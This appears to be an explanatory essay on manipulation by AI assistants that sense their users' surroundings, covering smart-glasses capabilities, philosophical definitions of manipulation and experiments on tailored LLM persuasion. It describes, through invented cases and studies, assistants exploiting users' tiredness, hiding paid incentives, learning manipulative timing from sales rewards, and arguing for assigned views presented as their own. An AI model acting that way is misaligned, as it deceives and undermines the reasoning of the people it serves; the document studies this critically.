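# Manipulation by AI assistants that continuously sense a person's surroundings

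## Background: what a context-aware assistant can know about its user

A context-aware assistant is an AI assistant that can sense its user's situation as it changes, without the user describing it, and can speak or show things to the user. It may run on glasses, earbuds, a pendant or a phone. Context means facts about the user's present situation, such as where they are, what they are doing, who is with them, the state of their body, and what they and others have just said. The term excludes lasting facts such as age or personality because a company can learn those from a questionnaire. Continuous context access is the ability to keep sensing the situation without a prompt from the user.

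Information about a user's surroundings makes an assistant more useful. For example, it can help the assistant explain what the queue in front of the user is for. The same information could also help the assistant's maker, or a sponsor (a third party whose aims the assistant serves), change what the user believes or does. Such influence is manipulation when it bypasses or undermines the user's reasoning. An early source of this concern is Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who built an augmented-reality system at a US Air Force laboratory in the 1990s and later wrote *The Manipulation Problem* (2023). Rosenberg fears that a conversational assistant could pursue a sponsor's goal by reading the user's reaction to each remark and adjusting the next, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating to reach a set temperature. Wearable sensors would give such a system far more information about the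 user's reactions than typed replies do.

Few studies have directly measured the influence of assistants that sense their users' surroundings. Most of the relevant experiments gave a chatbot a written profile of the person it addressed, or timed phone advertisements by location. How well those results apply to sensing assistants depends partly on what such assistants can learn about their users.

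### From sensor to message

Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, describe smart glasses as a loop that runs again at every moment *t*:

(yₜ, sₜ₊₁, αₜ) = F(oₜ, sₜ, qₜ; B)

oₜ stands for a recent stretch of observations: video from the wearer's viewpoint, speech and background sound, motion and position, cues such as gaze and hand movement, explicit commands, and the device's own state and permissions. sₜ is stored knowledge, qₜ is the user's intent, and B represents the limits of battery, heat, weight and network. The function F produces feedback that the user hears or sees (yₜ), an updated store (sₜ₊₁) and sometimes an action such as setting a reminder (αₜ). Because the updated store is used in the next round, a remark made at lunchtime can shape a message sent at six. Zhang and colleagues allow qₜ to be either stated or inferred. An assistant that infers what its user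 wants can send a proactive message, meaning one the user did not ask for.

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of this loop. The system connects a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses through a phone to Google's Gemini Live model, which is connected in turn to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can browse the web, send email and search stored notes. The camera delivers 24 frames a second, and the phone forwards about one of them. Audio streams in chunks of a tenth of a second. An hour of use therefore gives the model about 3,600 pictures and continuous sound. Because the model receives raw audio instead of a transcript, the input includes tone of voice.

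Suppose someone wears such a system for an hour after work. The example is invented, but research systems already perform most of the steps. At half past five, the calendar shows back-to-back meetings since nine, and the motion sensors register walking. GPS places the wearer on a street with a supermarket and a pharmacy. Ten minutes later, the camera picks up shelves and price labels, which show that the wearer has entered the supermarket. The microphones pick up a second voice nearby. The wearer calls this person Ana, and stored conversations mention an Ana who came to dinner last month. The wearer yawns and says, "I'm worn out." A language model can now combine this information to infer that the wearer is tired and in a supermarket with a friend. The assistant might then suggest, "You could skip cooking tonight. The pizza Ana liked is in the next aisle."

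Most of the personal content in that statement came from words. The wearer said they were tired and named the friend, and a calendar and stored conversations supplied much of the rest. Earlier research prototypes relied on the same sources. OS-1, an eyewear system that Xu and colleagues presented in *Can Large Language Models Be Good Companions?* (2023), combined what the wearer saw and heard with a memory of past conversations, so its small talk could draw on shared experience.

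The term "always-on" can mislead. The four people who tried VisionClaw in daily life were members of the research team, and they used it for 25.8 hours over 55 person-days, or about 28 minutes per person per day, in sessions with a median length of 16 minutes. Only 39% of their 555 interactions used the camera. Battery life partly explains this limited use, and the system has an audio-only mode for longer outings. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that commercial designers save power. A very low-power chip monitors motion and wake words (the phrases that activate an assistant) all the time, while the main processor sleeps until the user or some event wakes it. Heavier reasoning happens in the cloud. Even a device that waits for its wake word therefore processes sound continuously, although only to detect that phrase.

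Although sessions were short, the system could still draw on a long memory. One VisionClaw user realised partway through a casual chat that it was worth keeping and told the system to save it, including what had already been said. Another imported years of Google, Facebook and ChatGPT logs, then asked on a walk, "When did I meet him for the first time?"

### Location, activity and company

Location is the most familiar of these inferences. According to the US government's GPS information site, a phone under open sky typically fixes its position to within about five metres, and buildings and trees make the fix worse. An error of that size may hide whether the user is in a pharmacy or the bar next door. Satellite signals are weaker still indoors, where the assistant has to rely on the camera to read signs or recognise a scene. In San Francisco, a VisionClaw user looked at a crowd near a pier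 and asked what the line was for; the system worked out the location and identified a ferry queue. Other prototypes can locate the wearer precisely inside a room, but only with a map prepared in advance.

Reading small print is less dependable. In a laboratory test with 12 participants, Liu and colleagues asked people to turn a printed receipt into a note listing the shop, the items and the total. VisionClaw succeeded 58% of the time, compared with an average of 85% across all four tasks. This suggests that inferring purchases or prices from what a wearer glances at may be unreliable.

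Smart glasses can infer a wearer's activity from movement. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 papers, describes glasses that combine head and eye motion to tell walking, cycling and reading apart. Others emit inaudible sound and analyse the echoes from the face and upper body, which change with each movement. Mahmud and colleagues (2024) tested one of these echo systems, ActSonic, in 19 homes on 27 everyday activities, without training data from the participants. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed activities and false alarms, was 93.4% when participants performed activities on instruction and 86.6% when they went about their lives as they pleased.

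Recognizing what someone is doing over a normal week is probably harder than that drop suggests. The public datasets that Gao and colleagues list are small. One covers eight activities by 20 people, and another covers 30 actions by 16 people in three settings. The survey finds long-term use, social settings and life outside the laboratory poorly represented. An activity label also leaves out the purpose. Eye movements can show that someone is reading, but distinguishing a novel from a debt collector's letter requires the camera.

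Detecting the wearer's company is harder because it involves several questions. The easiest is whether a second person is speaking, because a voice reaches the microphones around the frame at slightly different times and strengths, and software can use those differences to separate the wearer from a partner. Working out who said what is harder. In one experiment that Gao and colleagues review, feeding only the separated voices to a speech recogniser improved transcription of the wearer but worsened transcription of the partner. Training on separated and unseparated sound together raised accuracy overall. CHiME-8 MMCSG, a public benchmark for this task, contains about 26 hours of conversation from 138 people and scores systems on errors in the words they assign to each speaker.

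An assistant may learn the name of the person the wearer is talking to from a calendar entry or the conversation itself, and Yuan and colleagues note that some glasses support face recognition and can generate a virtual contact card. The assistant still has to guess that person's relationship to the wearer from what people say and how they behave, and word-error scores do not measure whether it guesses correctly. SocialMind, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2024, makes similar guesses during live conversation. It reads the other person's words and nonverbal cues through augmented-reality glasses, infers some of their interests and background, and shows the wearer suggestions for what to say next.

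These errors compound. If software judged place, activity and company correctly nine times out of ten each, and the mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only about 73% of the time. Real mistakes are seldom independent, since a dark room makes several inferences harder at once, but the calculation supports Zhang and colleagues' warning that accurate components do not prove that a whole system works. Observations also become outdated before the assistant's message arrives, and a mistake can be stored in memory and distort later advice. An advertiser might tolerate a wrong guess one time in four, but a person relying on the assistant for medication reminders could not.

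### Bodily signals and emotions

Glasses sit close to the skin, eyes and mouth, and the prototypes surveyed by Gao and colleagues use that position to record skin conductance, skin temperature, blinking, breathing and changes in blood volume at the ear. One prototype estimates 52 parameters of facial movement from echoes. Another measured heartbeat from tiny head motions in short trials with people who kept mostly still.

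All of these are measurements of the body. Skin conductance rises when someone is angry, but also when they climb stairs or enter a warm shop. To infer emotion from such measurements, developers need another model, trained on examples that somebody has labelled "angry" or "calm", and those labels are the least reliable part. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019), a review of research on facial movement, found that people scowl only a minority of the times they are angry and often scowl for other reasons, so a camera that detected every scowl could still miss most of the anger.

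An assistant can guess a user's state more accurately when it also senses the user's surroundings. A system called EMOShip classifies emotions more accurately on average when it combines features of the wearer's eyes with the scene the wearer is looking at. CASES estimates reading difficulty and mind wandering better from gaze and text together than from either alone. Gao and colleagues caution that such gains hold for the particular states and labels each study used. In the supermarket example, the label "tired" rested on both a yawn, which had several possible causes, and the wearer's own remark, which was much better evidence. An assistant that has only the yawn may still apply the label and send the message, even if the label is wrong.

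### Devices and assistants in late 2026

Most AI glasses on sale capture images only on request. Meta's current models need a button press or a wake word before they capture anything, as Park (2026) explains in *Meta's New Smart Glasses Would Record You*. Meta advertises its display glasses with questions such as "Hey Meta, is this a good source of fiber?" Google and Samsung followed in November with glasses in frames by Gentle Monster and Warby Parker. Preorders are open, as Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google and Samsung's smart glasses are here, and they're cheaper than Meta's*.

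Assistants may not always wait for the user to turn on a sensor. *Google's next Gemini trick could change how you use Android XR glasses* (Gangwar, October 2026) describes code in the Google app that would let Gemini turn on the glasses' camera by itself to answer a question about the surroundings, probably with a setting to disable this. The wearer would still ask the question, but the software would decide when to use the camera. *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a "super-sensing" prototype that could take photographs every few seconds and sample sound throughout the day. Meta says it will not store the raw footage, which leaves open what happens to the information extracted from it. The company has not announced a release date.

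Pendants and clips that record continuously are already on sale, and they mainly record sound. Amazon bought one maker, Bee, in July 2025. Bee's newest models, the Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse, attach to the body or to a phone and summarise the conversations around them, as Shukla (2026) reported in *Amazon's New Gadgets Include An AI Assistant That's Always Listening To You*. Forristal (2026) describes several rivals in *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about*. One of them, a $129 pendant called Friend, sends its owner proactive messages, such as wishing them luck before an interview. Forristal also says that Friend recognises tone and mood, but this is a product description rather than a test result. Meta's newest device, the Muse Charm, is a $299 pocket gadget with two cameras that went on sale in December. It works on request, with a button that wakes its agent, according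 to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget with its own 5G* (2026).

| Device | Captured without a request | Captured or done on request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's current camera glasses | No photographs or video | Photographs, video, answers about the scene | Park |
| Meta's "super-sensing" prototype (not on sale) | Photographs every few seconds, sampled sound | Answers about the day's events | The News International |
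| Muse Charm | Nothing announced | Meeting notes, reminders, purchases | TechSpot |
| Bee | Conversations, unless the user mutes it | Answers about earlier conversations | Forristal |
| Friend | Surrounding sound | Conversation with the user | Forristal |
| Omi | Conversations, which ChatGPT processes | Summaries, to-do lists, advice | Forristal |

A phone assistant with access to its user's accounts may have as much information about the user as any of these. Muse, the agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can connect to a user's Google Workspace and bank accounts, fill in forms and pay bills, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas." Even without photographs, a calendar and a bank feed could indicate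 to such an agent that its user is short of time and money. Meta requires the user's approval for purchases on the Charm, but TechSpot found no statement of how long the company keeps audio from meetings. Meta's main business is advertising, so it has a commercial interest in how such information is used.

These products have met resistance from the start. Friend spent more than a million dollars on advertisements in the New York subway, and according to The Gadgeteer's *AI Wearables Stopped Being a Joke, Here are 5 Winners* (2026), the graffiti on them drew more press than the pendant. In August, a woman told CBS News "I had no say" after a stranger secretly filmed her with Meta glasses. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the glasses were "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders", as Mangalam (2026) reported in *Senators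 send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*. They gave Meta until 25 November to reply. Even so, shipments of glasses without displays more than doubled in 2025, according to market figures that Gao and colleagues cite.

The makers have responded mainly to concerns about covert recording. Meta issued a mandatory update to stop owners from disabling the recording light. Simons (2026) reported in *Here's how Samsung's smart glasses will keep perverts away (hopefully)* that Samsung promised one light facing outward, another facing the wearer, and a sensor that stops recording when the glasses come off. Meta has also announced audio-only glasses, which the consultancy Techsponential (2026), in *Meta Connect 2026*, interprets as a response to privacy concerns. Removing the camera protects bystanders from being photographed, but it does much less to limit what an assistant can learn about its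 user. In the supermarket, the assistant learned both Ana's name and that the wearer was tired through the microphone.

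## What separates manipulation from persuasion

In the supermarket, the assistant suggested a pizza to a wearer who was tired and shopping with a friend. Whether this was helpful or manipulative depends largely on why the assistant chose that pizza and that moment, so its words alone are not enough to tell.

Most researchers use "persuasion" to mean any communication that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion does this with reasons and evidence that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses or undermines the person's reasoning, but this test is hard to apply. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) shows why. If "bypasses" means that reasoning plays no part at all, hypnosis counts as manipulation but guilt trips do not. If it covers every influence other than a reason, even dressing well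 for a job interview counts. Philosophers have therefore tried to say more precisely what goes wrong in manipulation.

Four invented cases help to compare their answers. In each of them, everything the assistant says is true.

- Lunch tip: At one o'clock, the assistant notices that its user has not eaten since breakfast. It mentions a good noodle bar around the corner that has free tables.
- Paid lunch tip: The assistant says the same words at the same moment, but the noodle bar pays the assistant's maker for every customer it sends. The user does not know this.
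- Late-night offer: A fitness app costs a third less per month if the user pays for a year. The assistant could mention this at breakfast, but it waits until the user is tired and less likely to ask questions.
- Charity appeal: Over dinner, the assistant reads out an appeal for flood victims and offers to send £20. It speaks up then because a friend who gives generously is at the table, watching.

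### Coercion, deception and nudging

Coercion removes a person's acceptable options. If the assistant locked the user's phone until they donated, the user could still reason well but would have only one sensible choice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes coercion as "forced restriction of the decision-making space". None of the four cases is coercive, but the charity appeal does apply pressure, and pressure comes in degrees. An early account in medical ethics, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The doctor has neither convinced the patient nor left them without a choice, and the account places manipulation between these two.

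Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, so a manipulator need not deceive. The paid lunch tip comes closest to deception. The noodle bar is as good as the assistant says, but the user probably assumes the assistant picked it on merit. Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that misleading someone about one's aims is deception in a broad sense, even without a false statement.

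A nudge changes how options are presented to people without changing the options themselves. For example, an employer nudges staff to save by enrolling them in a pension by default and letting them opt out. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) examines a well-known defence of nudging by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that nudges are inevitable because every form has some default, so there is no point in objecting to them in general. An assistant's maker could make the same argument about timing, since every message has to arrive at some moment.

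The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defence with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, some people will happen to hear about the yearly plan late at night, but that does not excuse an assistant that waits until they are tired to mention it. Koralus also doubts that framing matters as often as the defence implies. Researchers have had to work hard to find framing effects large enough to matter, and some of these shrink as people gain experience.

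The late-night offer counts as a nudge because the user can refuse it and the price is the same all day. Placing fruit at eye level in a cafeteria also counts as a nudge. Calling something a nudge therefore doesn't settle whether it is manipulative.

### Hidden influence

In debates about technology, the most prominent view is that manipulation is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily notice it. Only covertness is strictly necessary for manipulation, while exploiting a vulnerability is the means.

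This does not require people to know everything that affects them. Shoppers don't know exactly why a shop arranged its shelves as it did, but they can make reasonable assumptions. The problem arises when someone deliberately makes those assumptions false. A user who gets a lunch tip assumes that it came because it was lunchtime. That is true of the ordinary tip but not of the paid one, so the paid tip is manipulative if it changes where they eat. The late-night offer is a clearer case, because the assistant exploits the user's tiredness by waiting, and the user doesn't know that it waited. The charity appeal is manipulative if the user takes its timing for an accident. If they realise that the assistant spoke up because of the friend, they are under pressure but have not been manipulated.

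Klenk thinks this last result is wrong, and gives examples of manipulation that is not hidden. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She can see what he is doing, but feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that she gave in to a bad reason that she was free to reject. That reply is consistent, but it excludes guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulation.

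Klenk's other objection matters more for assistants. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, then whether a car salesman's flattery counts as manipulation depends on whether the buyer sees through it. A company could then claim to have ended manipulation by teaching its users to spot it, without changing how its product behaves.

### Induced mistakes

In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms", meaning the ideals that each kind of mental state should meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it focuses on something that matters less to the choice at hand.

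This definition covers trickery better than pressure. A parent who buys a new phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have no false beliefs. Noggle's 2025 book therefore widens the definition to any influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be either a faulty mental state or an akratic choice, which is a choice against one's own better judgement, like the parent's.

The lunch tip causes no mistake. In the paid version, the user is mistaken about the adviser rather than the lunch. If they went because they trusted the assistant's judgement, the tip worked through a false belief and was manipulative. If they went only because tables were free, the false belief did not affect their choice. The late-night offer is manipulative if the user thinks about the discount and never about whether they will still be exercising in March. A user who would also have accepted at breakfast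 has made no mistake, although the assistant may still have tried to cause one. Someone who responds to the charity appeal by giving away rent money out of embarrassment acts against their own judgement, but someone who gives because the friend's example reminds them of their own values does not.

Applying this definition requires a standard for what counts as a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether to use the manipulator's standard or an objective one, and the manipulator's standard is awkward to apply when the manipulator is software. Steering that improves a decision is another difficult case. Suppose your friends want you to drink less, so they secretly arrange for accurate articles about alcohol to appear in your feed. Your beliefs become more accurate, but you might still feel manipulated when you find out.

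### Careless influence

For Klenk, what matters is how the influencer chose the method. A manipulator M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if two conditions hold:

1. M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S the reasons, if any, that S has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The practical test is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had shown the other person no reason at all. Klenk's example is a meditation app that sends notifications. If the notifications didn't help people see a reason to meditate, would the designers still send them to increase use of the app? The notifications are manipulative if so, but not if the designers would have dropped them. Whether the user actually has a good reason to meditate makes no difference.

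Even the unpaid lunch tip can fail this test. If the assistant's maker has found that midday tips keep people using the product, and the assistant would send a useless tip just as readily, the tip is manipulative even though the user gets a good lunch. The paid tip is manipulative if the assistant would have made the recommendation for the commission whatever the food was like, and telling the user about the commission does not change that. The late-night offer is a harder case because the lower price is a real reason to accept it. The carelessness is in the wait, so the offer is manipulative only if its timing counts as part of the method. It should count, since the assistant chose the hour for its effect. The charity appeal fails for a similar reason, even if the user sees through it, because a friend's presence at dinner is not a reason to help flood victims.

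Under this definition, much ordinary selling is manipulative. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Parents often influence small children without showing them reasons, for example, and he suspects that this is often permissible. His test can therefore identify influence that deserves a closer look, but a separate moral argument is needed to show that any of it should stop.

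### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

To test a language model for manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues define it as influencing someone's decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the failure to respect a person's own deliberation, and they hold that every attempt at manipulation involves it, even one that fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

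The researchers measured manipulative propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, separately from persuasive efficacy, or how far people change their beliefs or actions after dealing with it. They did so because a developer can observe what a model says before release, but not what happens to its users a year later. In their experiments, propensity did not reliably predict efficacy.

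The ordinary lunch tip does neither kind of harm. The late-night offer does process harm immediately, but does outcome harm only if the user stops exercising in February and has paid until December. The charity appeal does process harm if it works by shaming the user, but it is debatable whether giving £20 to a good cause harms the giver. The paid lunch tip is the hardest to classify. Akbulut and colleagues require rational persuasion to have transparent goals, and this tip's goal is concealed. But the user can still weigh everything the assistant said about the restaurant, and may enjoy the meal.

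| Case | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Careless influence | Circumvented reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch tip | No | No | Only if the assistant would have sent a useless tip too | No |
| Paid lunch tip | Yes, if it changes the user's choice | If misplaced trust decided the matter | If the commission would have secured the tip anyway | Unclear |
| Late-night offer | Yes | If tiredness led the user into a mistake | Yes, because of the timing | Yes |
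| Charity appeal | Only if the user misses the reason for the timing | If the user gives against their own judgement | Yes | If it works by shaming the user |

The late-night offer comes closest to a case that everyone would condemn. The definitions differ most on the charity appeal, and they would also differ sharply on a paid tip if the payment were disclosed. An investigator would need different evidence for each definition. To show hidden influence, the investigator would have to find out what the user knew. To show a mistake, they would have to compare the user's decision with the one the user would have made when rested. They might find evidence of carelessness in the assistant's instructions and training, without any evidence from the user.

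### True statements and prior agreement

All four definitions allow for manipulation by true statements. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both statements describe the same risk, but some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. An assistant has more ways to influence a choice than the surgeon, because it can also choose when to speak and who is present when it does. It cannot say everything it knows, so it has to select some facts and leave out others. The selection becomes suspect when the assistant picks a fact because of how it will affect the user's judgement, rather than because it is relevant to the user's decision.

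Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people cannot consent to an influence they do not know about. Someone who switches on "personalised suggestions" has not agreed to let the assistant wait until they are tired. If they knew about the waiting and agreed to it, the late-night offer would not be manipulative on the hidden-influence view, because it would no longer be hidden. On Klenk's view it could still be manipulative, because the agreement does not change why the assistant chose the hour. Klenk imagines a marketing specialist called Zaire who is about to turn 30 and keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

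A person's agreement seems to affect whether manipulation is wrong more than whether it has taken place. People who go to the theatre or play poker accept that others will work on their emotions or mislead them, and nobody wrongs them by doing so. Similarly, a user might ask an assistant to nag them whenever they are about to order a third takeaway in a week. The user chose that tactic with a clear head and for their own purpose. An agreement the assistant obtained from an exhausted user at midnight would carry much less weight, because manipulation is widely thought to undermine consent.

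### When nobody intended it

So far in the late-night offer example, the assistant has waited on purpose. But it could instead have sent offers at random hours, recorded sales and gradually settled on 11 p.m. In that case, nobody at the company would have decided to exploit tired people, and perhaps nobody would know that the assistant does.

Carroll and colleagues wrote their paper about cases like this one. They sort definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. One can check for this by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person:

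message → user's state → purchase → reward

The length of time over which the system maximises its reward also matters. A system that learns to maximise its total reward over many steps has an incentive to change the user's state now if that makes later rewards easier to get, for instance by getting the user into the habit of shopping late at night. A system that maximises only the next reward has no incentive to create the habit, although it could still exploit the user's tiredness tonight.

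An incentive does not prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. An incentive is not strictly necessary either, because an untrained system could in principle produce manipulative messages by chance. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a notion of intent, which they define without reference to consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One promising test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. If the user took a long nap and the assistant moved its offer from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m., that would suggest it was tracking the user's tiredness rather than the time.

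Covertness and harm are also difficult to measure. Asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say that they did. Establishing harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but people's preferences change even when nobody manipulates them. If every change counted as harm, a news service would be harming its readers whenever it changed their preferences by informing them.

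On the question of whose intention counts, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) would allow a court or regulator to consider the designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention or, as in negligence law, the effects that someone could have foreseen. Foreseeable effects suit the 11 p.m. offer best, because a company that rewards its assistant for sales and lets it sense when people are tired has every reason to expect such offers. Carroll and colleagues likewise insist that designers remain responsible when their systems behave in ways they did not plan.

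Klenk's definition works well here because carelessness does not require a plan to exploit anyone. In 2021, he also asked whether machines could aim to reveal reasons at all, since most could not represent causes. That doubt is weaker now that language models can discuss causes and reasons at length. But a model that can give users good reasons may still have learned to send whatever messages lead to sales.

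### Whether a precise definition is possible

Some philosophers, including two described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think it is a mistake to search for a definition of manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argues that the word is connected to many features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on impulses, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen thinks that cases resemble clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. For Cohen, the cases are united by the metaphor of operating a person as if they were a mechanism.

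A more radical argument comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to. It starts from the fact that people do not have fixed goals. They work out what they want partly by talking to others, so good advice and manipulation both change their goals. People tell the two apart by asking whose will an action came from. If Bob tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, the act seems to be Bob's. But this test treats a person's will as if nothing caused it, and every real decision has causes. For a system that could predict people very well, advice and manipulation would both be ways of producing a result. People also tend to call influence "manipulation" when they dislike it and "counsel" when they welcome it.

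The obvious fixes also have problems. One fix is to forbid an AI system from changing what people want, compared with what they would have wanted had it done nothing. Read strictly, that rule might prevent the system from telling them important facts. Another is to require the system to be indifferent to what people end up believing, which is a problem because good teachers care whether their pupils understand.

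The best reply is that people can criticize and regulate manipulation without a precise definition. Barnhill argues that it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, and then ask whether that feature is objectionable. Sunstein doubts that any definition will capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough to support a legal right against some forms of manipulation. The distinction also doesn't require people's choices to be uncaused. Advice and manipulation both influence choices, but the effect of advice depends more on the quality of the argument. Suppose the yearly plan had been a bad deal. If the user would then have refused it at breakfast but accepted it at 11 p.m., the late hour would have determined a choice that should have depended on the argument. An experimenter could test this by varying the price and the hour.

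This reply is good enough for judging a product on sale today. It works less well as a goal for training a very capable system, because a system trained to satisfy an approximate definition may find forms of influence that the definition doesn't cover.

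## Fitting the argument to the person

An assistant built to sell the yearly fitness plan could wait for an evening when the buyer is tired. It could also change what it says about the plan to suit the buyer, an approach researchers have studied far more than timing. They give a chatbot lasting facts about a person, such as age, job or personality, and tell it to argue accordingly. This is profile tailoring, whereas situational tailoring fits the message, or its timing, to the person's present circumstances.

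Two recent papers use terms that blur the distinction. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) calls its method "context-based personalization", and *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) calls its method "contextualization". In both, the "context" came from a questionnaire that participants filled in earlier in the session. Neither assistant could detect where participants were, who was with them or whether they were tired. Both papers study profile tailoring, as do all the experiments below.

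### How a profile changes an argument

Suppose the user is a reserved nurse in her forties who has two children and prefers security to novelty. A standard pitch for the yearly fitness plan might list the price and the number of classes. A tailored pitch could describe a twenty-minute workout between shifts, emphasise that the price is fixed for a year and say little about new classes. It could also appeal to her values by presenting exercise as a way to stay well for her family, and keep the tone calm. Both pitches could be accurate and recommend the same purchase.

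Yazan and colleagues describe several reasons why this might persuade her. A message about her own life seems relevant, so she is more likely to pay attention and think the argument through, which psychologists call the central route to persuasion. The message also feels familiar, and people may take familiarity as a sign that a source is trustworthy. Psychologists call this reliance on surface cues the peripheral route.

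The difference matters when judging whether a pitch is manipulative. If her shifts determine whether she will ever use the app, mentioning them gives her a reason she can examine. Hospital jargon gives her no information about the plan, and if it persuades her by making the assistant sound like a colleague, it has bypassed her judgement. Relevance can also work against the seller, because it can lead her to read more closely, which makes her more likely to notice a weak argument.

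People were tailoring messages to their readers before chatbots existed. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which text fitted to readers' characteristics was more effective at changing their behaviour. Language models make it practical to tailor text for everyone, but whether tailoring makes the models more persuasive is disputed.

### Evidence that tailoring works

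Some of the first experiments with language models asked people to judge advertisements. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3 one-line prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants compared this ad with one written for someone reserved and quiet. Extraverts tended to prefer the extraverted ad, and a similar pattern held for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. Telling people that an AI had tailored the ads to personalities made no detectable difference.

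People who like an advertisement may still not buy the product. In a later preregistered study, 320 people each saw one phone ad and one political speech about climate change. They rated messages that matched their personality or politics as more effective, but they were not detectably more willing to spend or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which matched real political ads to readers' openness to experience, likewise measured how persuasive people thought the ads were.

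*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in opinion after a debate. Its 900 American participants held ten-minute written debates with either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person without them (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

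That figure combines the effect of facing a machine with the effect of the machine having a profile, so it doesn't measure personalisation alone. The comparison that does is between GPT-4 with the profile and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) due to a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in odds at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and P = 0.07. The data still lean towards a benefit, but they are compatible with anything from no benefit to more than a doubling of the odds.

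Rahman and colleagues report the clearest positive result. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an assistant running on GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The data on the companies supported any order. The researchers assigned the assistant a ranking before they knew the participant's choice, and the assistant argued for it and presented it as its own judgement.

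For half the participants, the assistant had a profile that included their age group, occupation, household income, location and values. It had to connect every reply to at least one concrete fact about the participant's life. For instance, it might tell someone who valued security, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The other half heard the same evidence in the same sequence of arguments, but from an assistant without the profile. That assistant could still see each participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, so it was not entirely generic.

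Without the profile, 35.0% of participants changed their ranking (42 of 120). With it, 59.2% did (71 of 120). Some of them could have moved away from the assistant's view, so the researchers also measured the distance between two rankings *x* and *y*:

F(x, y) = Σ |position of each stock in x − its position in y|

If a participant ranks the companies B, A, C and the assistant ranks them A, B, C, then A and B are each one place off and the distance is 2. If the participant then adopts the assistant's order, the distance falls to 0, a movement of 2. Participants moved towards the assistant by an average of 1.48 with the profile and 0.98 without it. The difference of 0.5 is equivalent to one more participant in every four making the swap in this example.

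The researchers separately varied whether the assistant's style matched the participant's personality. Matching had no reliable effect on the rankings after they corrected for the number of tests.

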